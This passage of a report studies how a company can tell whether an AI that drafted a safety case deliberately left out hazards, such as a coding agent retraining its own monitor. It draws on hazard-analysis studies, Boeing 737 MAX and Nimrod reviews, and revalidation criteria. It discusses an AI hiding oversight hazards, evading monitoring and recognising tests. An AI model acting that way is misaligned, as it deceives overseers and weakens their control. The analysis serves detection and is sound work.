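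Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, is more optimistic about AI as a second check. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, Radpour multiplies the two rates and concludes that together they miss only 6%. This assumes that they err independently. If the AI misses 60% of the hazards that the person misses, together they miss 12%. That is twice Radpour's figure but still less than the person's 20%, so an AI can find hazards that the person missed even when their errors are far from independent.

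The company should therefore pool the hazards the models list rather than take a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but 15 random guessers would do about as well (98.7%) on a test with four options per question. The difficulty is in recognising which answer is right, so in a hazard analysis a person has to judge each entry, even if only one model suggested it.

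The models also need access to the system itself. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer from another family has no basis for identifying what nobody specified. A second model that reads only the drafting AI's description of the coding agent will have no more reason than the first to consider the job that retrains the monitor.

Once the blind team has fixed its list, the company can let other models search for hazards too, as long as they cannot read the old case. These models may be most useful if the drafting AI withheld hazards it knew about, because a model with no reason to withhold them might list them at once. If the drafting AI did not know about the hazards, a second model is more likely to miss them too. The assessor should add the models' valid hazards to the list but base the estimate of what is missing on the human team's original list.

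## Telling steered omissions from ordinary ones

The blind team listed 12 hazards that the drafting AI had left out. Models that aren't steering the safety case also leave out hazards, so the company needs to know what those models usually omit before it can suspect steering.

### What models miss without steering

Researchers began testing chatbots on hazard analysis in 2023, and most of the results are outdated because they concern models several generations old. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. Each question paired one action with one dangerous event, such as whether turning the heater on too early could make the water too hot. Most of the answers contained something useful, but 59% contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose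 from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex.

The researchers supplied the questions, so they did not measure which dangers ChatGPT would have overlooked. But in early trials ChatGPT brought up other dangerous events, such as the water freezing, so they added "There are no more dangerous events" to the prompt. Asking for a fixed number of items can also shorten a list. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, asked GPT-4o for 50 items per prompt. If an engineer asked the drafting AI for two dozen hazards, that alone could explain why it stopped at 24.

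Later models produced convincing worksheets with poor content. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same plant diagram. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) applies guide words to each part of a plant. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures for staff. An assessor who saw that preference in the coding agent's safety case might think the AI was avoiding technical limits on itself, but these four models showed it when analysing an industrial plant.

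Siddique mistakenly credits that study to Qi. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on emergency braking and electricity demand, and concluded that it may be inadequate without human intervention. Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) likewise found that ChatGPT-4's work needed expert correction.

Other results are more favourable. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024) report that AI widened the coverage of a hazard analysis and helped find risks that people had not recognised. Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium also compared models with experts. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had a system expert review a model's analysis of a portable water plant for coverage and accuracy. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language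 Models*, Seldon (2025) compared models' hazard analyses with those of experienced engineers and concluded that models could assist engineers but should not replace them.

The kinds of hazard that models miss matter more here than their overall scores. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* reviews 90 papers and lists missed rare hazards and unstated assumptions among the recurring problems. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested five models from different developers on 60 scenarios. The models were almost perfect when one sensor passed its safety limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several sensors were high and each was still below its limit.

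Models have a similar weakness when they write defeaters. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one for a drone's battery. Analysts had written 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17. It also suggested five plausible doubts about the battery that the analysts had missed, including one about birds attacking the drone.

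The researchers noticed that some of the 17 missed defeaters questioned an unstated assumption. For example, one claim depended on monitoring a 10 MHz signal. The analysts doubted whether that was the right signal, but GPT-3.5 accepted it. The true miss rate may be higher than the measured one, because the collider's safety case was already public and the model may have seen it in training.

The omitted hazard, a retrained monitor, combines two actions that are each allowed, and the 24 hazards rest on the assumption that the monitor stays the same. A model that wasn't trying to hide this hazard could easily have missed it.

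There is little evidence on 2026 models. The best comes from Tetteh and colleagues, who had their hazard-analysis tool analyse itself. They had written 21 principles for how such a tool should analyse a system and eight for how people should govern it, such as logging every call to the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced text matching 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight governance principles. A weaker pair of models matched 12 analysis principles and three governance principles. The matches were found by keyword scan, and the models' instructions already contained the principles, so the task was easier than finding hazards unaided.

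The weaker pair missed five of the eight governance principles (63%) and nine of the other 21 (43%). This difference is only weak evidence that an AI was leaving out rules about its own oversight, because 14 random misses would include at least five governance principles about 30% of the time, and the stronger models missed none of the eight.

### Whether the omissions cluster where the AI had a stake

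An AI that steered a hazard list would have most reason to leave out hazards whose controls would restrict it. The drafting AI was a different model from the coding agent, so the company has to ask what the drafting AI could have gained from omitting hazards. If both worked in the same repositories under the same monitor, tighter permissions or closer monitoring for the agent would probably have applied to the drafting AI too.

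Two people who do not know which hazards the AI listed sort the blind team's 30 hazards by subject. They put ten under access or oversight.

| Subject of the hazard | On the AI's list | Missing from it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access or oversight | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Anything else | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| All | 18 | 12 | 30 |

If the subject made no difference, about four of the 12 missing hazards would concern access or oversight. To find the chance of eight or more, the assessor counts the ways in which 12 of the 30 hazards could be missing. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the chance is

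[C(10,8) × C(20,4) + C(10,9) × C(20,3) + C(10,10) × C(20,2)] / C(30,12) = 229,615 / 86,493,225 ≈ 0.003

This is Fisher's exact test, and it is one-sided because it counts only results that lean in the suspected direction.

The probability depends on how people sort the hazards. Moving two of the eight missing hazards to "anything else" would raise it to about 0.027. People therefore need to choose the categories before anyone sees which hazards are missing. An assessor who tried ten unrelated groupings would have nearly a 3% chance of finding at least one cluster as strong as the original one by luck.

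The test also treats each omission as a separate event. The drafting AI described retraining as maintenance, and that one decision might have caused several omissions. If three of the eight omissions came from that decision and the assessor counts them as one, the AI missed six of eight hazards, and the probability is about 0.011.

Even a very small probability would not prove steering, because it only suggests that the hazards' subject made a difference. Access and oversight hazards may be harder for models to find. Siddique cites a benchmark, Dokas's *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026), as finding that models' results varied significantly between categories of hazard. (Siddique's text and reference list name different authors for the benchmark, so the finding needs checking.) The manager's memo could also explain the omissions without steering, because it did not count losing sight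 of the agent as a loss. But the blind team had the same memo and still found these hazards.

### Giving other drafters the same task

The company can test whether the eight hazards are hard to spot by giving the March task to other models and to engineers who have seen neither list. Both need the prompt and documents that the drafting AI had. If the prompt is lost, the assessor should try several plausible versions, since a small change in wording can change which hazards a model lists. The training data of later models may include incidents that happened after March, which would make the hazards easier for them to spot than for the drafting AI.

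| Of the 8 hazards, other models miss | Engineers miss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 | About 7 | The hazards are hard to find from the March documents. |
| About 7 | About 2 | Models share a weakness, or several of them tend to leave such hazards out. |
| About 2 | About 2 | Something about the drafting AI or its working conditions was unusual. |

The middle row is hard to interpret. If models from several developers had all learned to play down hazards that concern AI, each would look normal compared with the others. Engineers are an imperfect check on this, because all eight hazards come from a list that people made and so may be ones people find easily.

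The last row would count most strongly against the drafting AI, but a weak model could produce the same result. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found in *Large language models powered system safety assessment* that ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive than Gemini's, so a shorter list may only reflect a weaker model. The assessor should therefore compare how many of the other 22 hazards each model misses. If the drafting AI misses four of these and the other models also miss about four, weaker general ability will not explain why it did so much worse on the eight.

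### Asking about the hazard in an unrelated context

A model cannot withhold a hazard that it would never have thought of. The company can test whether the drafting AI would think of a hazard by presenting the same danger in a setting where the AI has nothing to gain. For example, the company could describe a packing robot in a food factory that stores the pictures used to train an inspection camera and can start the camera's training itself, then ask what could go wrong. A good answer would mention that the robot could store bad pictures and retrain the camera to pass spoiled food.

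The question must not name the hazard. If the assessor asks whether the robot could spoil the camera's training, the model only has to agree, and its agreement does not show that it would have raised the hazard unprompted.

Changing the setting also changes the difficulty, so other models have to answer both versions. In the invented example, each group answers each version 20 times.

| | Names the hazard for the coding agent | Names it for the food factory |
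|---|---|---|
| Drafting AI | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Other models | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The top row alone doesn't show whether the factory question is easier, but the other models found the two versions almost equally easy. The drafting AI's low score for the coding agent therefore needs an explanation other than difficulty. If the other models had named the hazard only four times for the coding agent, the drafting AI's score would look ordinary.

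The drafting AI might still have omitted the hazard for a harmless reason. Its developer may have trained it to avoid speculating about AI systems that misbehave, in which case it would omit such hazards even with no stake in the result. To test this, the assessor can add another version about an AI at a different company, whose monitor has no connection with the drafting AI. If the drafting AI omits the hazard there too, general reluctance becomes a more likely explanation than an attempt to protect its own access.

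If the drafting AI names the hazard every time, that does little to clear it. It may have left the hazard out in March through carelessness, or it may have done so deliberately and then recognised the test. Asking it why it left the hazard out will not settle the matter either. The test also requires an isolated copy of the version that wrote the list, which the developer may have withdrawn.

### Hazards that vanished after an AI edit

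A hazard that disappears in an edit is more direct evidence of steering, because the AI had certainly seen it. For example, when an engineer asked the AI to remove duplicates, it merged the hazard of altered security logs into hazard 11. The AI may still have done this through bad editing.

The assessor can give the same draft and instruction to other models. If they merge the two entries in 12 of 20 attempts, the merger looks like a common mistake. If they never do, it looks unusual, although zero mergers in 20 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

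The assessor should also compare the edits with one another. Suppose engineers added ten hazards over several drafts, and the AI later removed all three about security logs or permissions but only one of the other seven. That pattern is suspicious, but by Fisher's test, four random removals would produce it with a probability of about 0.03, so the assessor still needs to see how other models edit the same drafts.

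Better records would make this easier. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording, for each defeater, the reason for including or dismissing it, its possible severity and the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can examine the reasoning later. The company could keep the same information for hazards. If the drafting AI had written "duplicate of hazard 11" beside the merger, the engineer might have noticed that backups do not protect the company from altered logs.

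### How much suspicion the tests justify

How much the results should change the company's opinion depends on how likely steering seemed beforehand. Reports of models at OpenAI concealing mistakes give some reason for concern, but those models were not analysing hazards. Anthropic and the DeepMind reviewers discussed a model undermining tests or monitoring only as a possibility.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often models withhold hazards, so the company has to choose a starting probability by judgement and test how much its conclusion depends on that choice.

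Suppose the company runs the March task many times with other models and counts how often their lists have a cluster of omissions as strong as the drafting AI's. The table shows the resulting probability of steering for two prior probabilities. It assumes that a steered list would always have such a cluster, so the figures are the highest probabilities this evidence could support.

| Ordinary lists with such a cluster | If steering seemed 1% likely beforehand | If it seemed 10% likely |
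|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5% | 36% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 92% |

If one in five ordinary lists has such a cluster, the 0.003 from Fisher's test means little. The company would need about 300 runs without such a cluster to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. Engineers can't produce that many lists as easily as models can, so the company would know least about how often people produce such a cluster.

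The assessor should not multiply the test results together as if they were independent, because a reluctance to discuss misbehaving AI could cause the cluster, the low score in the original setting and the merged hazard.

### Whether intent matters

A safety engineer could object that this investigation is a distraction. The agent can retrain its own monitor, and the same control would fix that whether the drafting AI hid the hazard or overlooked it. The tests may take weeks and end without an answer. The company might leave the gap open while they run, or relax if they find nothing suspicious.

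This is a good argument for fixing the known gaps first, but it is weaker for hazards nobody has found. If the drafting AI was merely poor at spotting combinations, the company should look for missing combinations. If it steered the list, the remaining gaps may be ones it expected people to miss, and the capture-recapture estimate of four missing hazards is probably too low.

Intent also affects which of the AI's other work the company should distrust. Suppose the AI wrote six other safety cases. If it tends to overlook combinations, it has probably done so in all six, including one for a payroll system in which it had no stake. If it was protecting its own access, similar omissions are most likely in the cases about AI agents and their monitors, and perhaps in code and test plans too. The developer and its other customers would also want to know about deliberate omissions, because they may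 rely on the same model for different work.

The company can act on this without proof of intent. Suppose a blind analysis of another safety case costs $40,000 and would find a steered gap if one existed, preventing a $2 million loss. If a steering AI would have left such a gap in half of its cases, the analysis pays for itself once the probability of steering reaches 4%, because 0.04 × 0.5 × $2 million is $40,000. Every figure in the table is above 4%. At these costs, the company should re-examine the other cases even if it thinks an ordinary omission is much more likely.

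More serious conclusions need stronger evidence. If the company tells the developer that its model deliberately hid a hazard, the developer may withdraw or retrain the model. If the accusation is false, the developer's engineers could end up looking for a motive when the real fault was a badly worded prompt. The company should therefore report what the model left out, what other drafters found using the same documents, and how the model answered in other settings. The developer can then repeat the tests with access to the model's training records.

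## What followed the failed hazard assessments of the Boeing 737 MAX and the Nimrod

No example of a steered safety case has been published. The closest records are of two aviation hazard assessments, both written by people, whose failures came to light through fatal crashes. Boeing added a flight-control function to the 737 MAX without properly examining what a single faulty sensor could make it do. The analysts of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, listed the hazard that later destroyed one of the aircraft but did not assess it properly.

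### How MCAS outgrew its assessment

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software in the 737 MAX's flight control computer. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Two sensors measure this angle, but a false reading from one was enough to activate the original MCAS.

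Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing everyone on board both planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The FAA (2020) concluded that false data from one sensor had activated MCAS on each flight.

After the second crash, the FAA asked a team from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how it had certified the flight controls. None of the FAA members had worked on the original certification. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

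Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as "minor", a class that does not require calculating a probability. It also identified a "hazardous" MCAS failure, whose probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it flies. This allowed the failure itself to be as likely as 1 in 10,000. The review team thought the 1-in-1,000 chance was meant for choosing flight tests and should not be used in the safety calculation.

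The ratings also depended on what pilots would do. The table compares some of Boeing's assumptions with what the review team and the FAA later found.

| Boeing's assumption | Later finding |
|---|---|
| Pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, when the stabilizer had moved little more than one degree. | No study supported the figure. Airline pilots in a NASA study took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. |
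| Repeated false activations were no worse than one, because pilots would correct each in turn. | MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot's correction, and neither crew could manage the repeated movements. |
| MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous 737. | The first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. |

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. Test pilots know which fault is coming, but airline pilots don't expect one. The three-second figure dates to at least 1968.

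Boeing analysed combinations of failures across the aircraft, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it considered only the combination it thought worst, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore never covered a single sensor whose false readings activated MCAS and also set off alarms that distracted the pilots.

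The certification rules made this gap easier to miss. For a new version of an existing aircraft, the manufacturer has to examine what it changed and what the changes affect. Boeing had not changed the sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, but the sensors affected MCAS. The coding agent's missing hazard also arises from a connection between parts that each look harmless alone. An assessor who examined only what the drafting AI had changed could miss it too.

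Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The safety assessment covered Revision C of the requirements, which had only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The review team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

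Boeing saw no need to revise the assessment because it considered high speed the critical condition. Its engineers also did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. An assessor could have confirmed that every statement about Revision C was true and still learned little about the aircraft that airlines were flying.

### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

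The FAA allows selected Boeing employees to approve parts of a certification on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, it initially let them accept about 40% of the certification plans and later delegated more. It first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated that too. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers.

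The review team found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and it reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It did not object to delegation in general, which most aviation authorities use.

The FAA received the hazard assessment only as a summary that omitted important assumptions and came too late to influence the design. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reports that the US transportation department's inspector general found that Boeing did not give the FAA its formal risk assessments of MCAS until November 2016 and January 2017. By then, the five-year certification had been under way for more than four years.

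Information about MCAS was also scattered across many documents and went to separate groups in the FAA. The group that judged pilot training did not fully understand MCAS because the draft operating manual no longer described it. These reviewers, like the engineers who edited the coding agent's hazard list, saw mostly what the drafter chose to show them.

### What the authorities reviewed before the 737 MAX returned

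Within nine days of the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved on its own. It regarded the order as temporary and told Boeing to work on the software. But the procedure still relied on pilots to recognise the problem and correct it in time, and the second crash came four months later. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB, the US accident investigator, expressed concern that neither crew had responded as the hazard assessments assumed. Its chairman said the pilots had faced several alarms at once.

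The Joint Authorities Technical Review submitted 12 main recommendations in October 2019. They were proposals from its members, who did not have to agree on them. Among the more detailed recommendations, the FAA was to make sure that manufacturers:

- write a new hazard assessment for each new function and use it to shape the design;
- assess the whole function, including the parts they have not changed;
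- examine every way an input can fail, and not only the worst case;
- support their assumptions with evidence.

The team also recommended that manufacturers have a safety group independent of the designers. The FAA says it took the relevant findings into account when deciding whether the 737 MAX should fly again, though it had not set up the review for that purpose.

The FAA delegated none of the approvals for the redesigned MCAS. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full time, and the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on it over 22 months, or about 33 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. Boeing still designed the changes and did most of the testing. The FAA spent about 50 hours on its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests.

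Boeing first focused on when MCAS should activate and reset. The FAA then looked more broadly at how MCAS worked within the Speed Trim System, the larger function that moves the stabilizer automatically. Boeing and the FAA also reviewed an integrated safety analysis of MCAS, which the review team had found missing from the original certification.

They found another hazard, an extremely unlikely fault in the flight control computer that would also require pilots to act quickly. The FAA listed it separately from the faulty sensor and the repeated activations that had contributed to the crashes. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops erroneous stabilizer commands. If Boeing had corrected only the faults behind the two crashes, the computer fault might have remained.

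Other groups checked the work too, with different scopes.

| Reviewer | What it examined | Where it started |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | The MCAS changes and related systems | Boeing's proposed changes, documents and test results |
| Technical Advisory Board | The MCAS redesign | Boeing's proposed corrections |
| EASA, the European regulator | The entire flight control system | MCAS, with information from Boeing and the FAA |

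The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2020) describes the board as an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts, none of whom had taken part in the original certification. EASA began its investigation with MCAS, according to its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, but soon widened it because of concern about the integrity of the flight controls as a whole. It also examined human factors.

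These reviewers could reach their own conclusions, but they were not fully independent. The FAA says all the aviation authorities reviewed the same data from Boeing. If those data lacked something important, several authorities could have missed the same hazard. EASA reduced this risk by asking its own questions about a larger part of the aircraft.

The FAA lifted its grounding order for the 737 MAX in November 2020. It had approved changes to an existing aircraft, and much of the original certification remained in place. The angle-of-attack sensors stayed, but MCAS now compared readings from both, and airlines had to test the sensors before flying each aircraft again. The FAA also required changes to manuals and pilot training.

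The FAA stopped relying on the assumption about pilots' reaction times for these failures, rather than asking for better evidence than the four-second figure. It required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The coding agent's company could make a similar change by removing the agent's permission to edit the monitor's training code. It would then not need to estimate how often a tired engineer would notice such an edit.

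All of this was a very broad and expensive repair. Boeing and the regulators kept the existing aircraft and its analyses and corrected them. Reviewers found another hazard during the repair because they went back over the whole function. None of the groups did a blind hazard analysis, so it is unknown how many more hazards one would have found on the 737 MAX.

### The Nimrod's unresolved fire hazard

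Nimrod XV230 caught fire on 2 September 2006 while supporting operations in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked into a compartment and ignited on an exposed hot-air pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

The Ministry of Defence commissioned the Nimrod safety case when the aircraft was already about 30 years old. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a ministry project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

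BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The critical fire hazard, H73, was both open and unclassified. The summary also describes errors of fact, analysis and risk categorisation throughout the company's work.

According to Army Technology, the head of the project team told the inquest that the hazard analysis had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable". BAE Systems had left this hazard, H73, unclassified, so the rating presumably came from the third phase. He also called it a "fundamental design flaw" to put fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe, and acknowledged that mistakes in the hazard assessment had prevented the team from identifying the fault.

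The review concluded that the safety case "missed the key dangers", even though H73 was in the file. A list can therefore include a danger and still give no protection from it. For the coding agent, the assessor would need to check how people resolved each of the 24 listed hazards, as well as look for missing ones.

### Why the Nimrod's reviewers approved the case

Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly. The ministry and QinetiQ could have asked how many hazards remained open, but they did not look closely enough to discover the truth. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review's complaint that they "did not ask some intelligent questions".

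The work itself was partly to blame. The review called it "archaeological" because the analysts looked for documents to support an old design when they should have done a fresh analysis.

A hot-air duct ruptured in 2004, a warning before the accident. *XV230 Chapter 13* also describes years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, while operations in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on it. Safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda". These pressures help explain why an independent adviser and a formal sign-off gave so little protection.

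### What changed after the Nimrod review

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* counts 90 recommendations in the review. One was to replace safety cases with "Risk Cases", which Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says were to be short, easy to understand and "home-grown". The "home-grown" requirement addressed the ministry's habit of paying a contractor to write the case and accepting the result with little challenge.

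Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected the Risk Case. Military aircraft still have safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual for writing them, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as an example in a chapter on common pitfalls. By the time the review appeared in October 2009, the ministry had appointed a chief airworthiness engineer to strengthen its checks, and the Nimrod was still in service.

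It is much harder to find out what replaced the Nimrod's safety case, or whether anyone searched for the aircraft's hazards again without using the old list. The documented changes mostly concern how the ministry would manage safety in future.

The Nimrod provides arguments for both repairing a safety case and restarting it. The team could have dealt with hazard H73 by repairing the case, since its entry already showed where to look. But many other entries would have remained unresolved, and the errors in risk categorisation gave little reason to trust that hazards marked as closed had been properly assessed. Building on the old analysis might therefore have saved less work than it first appeared to.

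### Differences when an AI drafted the case

The crashes gave investigators evidence of where to begin. Within days of the second 737 MAX crash, they had flight data and physical evidence linking it to the first, and they could work outwards from MCAS. Wreckage and photographs helped investigators trace the Nimrod fire to one compartment. The coding agent's company knows only that it no longer trusts the drafting AI. Without an accident to trace back to the retrained monitor, it could carefully repair the wrong part of the safety case.

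An accident also shows that a gap matters. Before the crashes, anyone who questioned the four-second assumption would have had to argue against a method that regulators had accepted for decades. The coding agent's assessor may face a similar argument from managers who point out that the agent has caused no harm.

The human drafters left other kinds of evidence. Boeing's engineers could explain why they thought low speed was less critical, and investigators could compare that explanation with the software revisions. Haddon-Cave could compare what BAE Systems implied at the 2004 meetings with the open entries in the company's files. The drafting AI's explanation of its choices would be much weaker evidence.

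BAE Systems' conduct is the closer comparison to a deliberate omission by an AI, but the unresolved hazard, H73, stayed in the file, and someone who asked for every open entry would have found it. If the drafting AI deliberately left out the retrained monitor, it would have had no reason to create an entry for it.

Boeing's continued role is also a poor model for the coding agent's company. The FAA needed Boeing to redesign the aircraft and supply test data, so when it lost confidence in Boeing, it checked the work more closely. The coding agent's company can rebuild the system model without the drafting AI, so it can exclude the AI from the new work entirely.

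## Deciding whether to repair the case or restart it

After excluding the drafting AI from new work, the company still has to decide how much of the AI's old work to keep. Chemical companies face a similar choice whenever they review an old hazard analysis, and engineers in that industry have published criteria for choosing.

### Update, retrofit or redo

US companies that handle highly hazardous chemicals must update and revalidate the hazard analysis of each process at least every five years. A qualified team must check that the analysis still matches the process. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 2019) allows no extensions to this deadline.

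The team does not have to start again each time. Primatech's *Regulatory Requirements and Expectations for PHA Revalidation* (2012), a consultancy's summary of the agency's letters, says a company may revise the old analysis, though a new one can be easier if the old one needs many edits. Primatech also lists reasons to revalidate before the five years are up, including known omissions and doubts about the quality of the old analysis, both of which apply to the coding agent's company.

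*Revalidating Process Hazard Analyses* (Frank and Whittle, 2001) sets out three approaches. It was written for the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-funded part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. *Best Practices for PHA Revalidations* (Bridges, Tew and Massello, 2018) explains when each approach to revalidating a process hazard analysis (PHA) is suitable. The last column applies that explanation to the coding agent.

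| Approach | When a company uses it | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Update | The old analysis is sound, but the system has changed or had incidents. | Add hazards from the tool installed in May. |
| Retrofit | The old analysis has gaps or errors that a team can correct. | Add the retrained monitor and a control for it. |
| Redo | The team was wrong, the method was too simple for the system, or the errors are beyond correction. | Start a new hazard analysis. |

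Engineers know what is missing for the retrained monitor and how to control it, so a retrofit looks sufficient for that part of the case. The company also has to decide whether to trust the other entries, the boundary and the severity ratings, because the same drafter chose them.

The second edition of CCPS's *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023) describes only two ways to revalidate an analysis, updating it and redoing it, and a company can combine them in one revalidation. Reviewers first judge the old analysis by its method, inputs and scope. They then look for poor use of the method, too little detail, logical errors, unrecorded hazards, and mistakes about how much risk is tolerable.

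To choose an approach, they also ask whether the requirements have changed significantly, whether the old analysis is deficient or unacceptable, and whether there have been too many changes or operating the process has revealed something significant.

The Center's criteria deserve more weight than those of Bridges and colleagues, who work for a consultancy that carries out revalidations. Consultants were the main writers of the Center's book too, but people from companies such as Shell, DuPont and 3M helped write it, and the peer reviewers included someone from OSHA.

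### Counting the drafting AI as a team member

Bridges and colleagues offer a checklist of five questions about the old analysis. They say one "No" probably means a redo, though requiring two sometimes makes more sense. The answers for the coding agent depend partly on who was on the team. The drafting AI described the system and wrote all 24 hazards, work the team and its leader would normally do, so it is counted as a team member in the table.

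| Question, shortened | Answer for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Was the leader trained and competent in the method? | No. The AI led the work in practice, and nobody had established its competence. |
| Did the team include people who operate the system and know it well? | No. Two safety engineers edited the draft, without anyone who runs the cluster. |
| Was the method rigorous enough for the system? | Unknown. The company has no record of a method. |
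| Did the team use an approved method or an equivalent? | Unknown, for the same reason. |
| Do the records show who took part and what they used, and do the findings look thorough? | No. The reasons for most decisions are missing, and the blind team found 12 more hazards. |

If the AI is counted as a tool, like a spreadsheet, and the two engineers as the team, the first answer might become "Yes", because the engineers were qualified. The second and fifth answers would still be "No", and the company would still have no record of a method.

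The Center's criteria lead to a similar result. The old analysis is deficient because the AI supplied the system description, which was the main input, set the scope without review, and proposed the acceptance criteria. The news that the AI concealed actions elsewhere is also a significant revelation.

IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), the work of a group that included Chevron and ExxonMobil, supports Bridges and colleagues' concern about a wrong team. It warns that an inexperienced team may have left serious risks undiscovered. Frank and Whittle also listed the make-up of the team among their essential criteria. The second edition groups the essential criteria under method, inputs and scope, which might suggest that a wrong team matters less than Bridges and colleagues think.

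When a chemical plant redoes its hazard analysis, the new analysis is less independent than the coding agent's case needs. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a team that checks its new findings against the previous report as it works through the guide words. *The Most Effective Approach to Updating PHAs* (2020), a conference paper, also suggests keeping the old analysis available for reference. This saves time if the old team was honest, but the coding agent's company needs a new analysis done without seeing the old one.

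### The argument for always restarting

Apparently nobody has argued in print that a company should always restart a safety case after losing trust in the AI that wrote it, but related work contains most of the argument for doing so. Siddique holds that if people only edit the hazards an AI identified, the AI's ability limits the quality of the analysis. *The Most Effective Approach to Updating PHAs* warns that a revalidation can turn into "blind agreement" with the old analysis, and calls it a misconception that a good revalidation can fix a bad analysis.

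On this view, patching the case always leaves the AI's framing in place. Engineers can add the retrained monitor as hazard 25, but they will still be using the boundary, severity ratings and division into claims that the AI chose. If that boundary leaves out the people who approve merges, even a perfect control for hazard 25 won't reduce the risk from tired approvers.

The argument for restarting is strong when the AI set the boundary, since every later decision depends on it. It is much weaker for decisions the AI could not have influenced. For example, the manager wrote the memo on losses before the AI produced anything, so the company would gain nothing by discarding it. If people did almost everything and the AI only suggested a few tests, most of a restart would be wasted work.

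A new team also misses hazards. If the company replaced the old list with the blind team's 30 hazards, it would lose six that it already knew about. It should therefore merge the two lists even if it restarts the case.

### Restarting from the highest decision the AI controlled

A more selective approach comes from how engineers modify safety systems. Standard 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) divides the work into phases. Engineers begin with the concept and scope, then analyse hazards and risks, and write the safety requirements after that.

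ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* explains the rule for changing safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state automatically. If a proposed change could affect safety, engineers return to the first phase the change affects and work forward from there.

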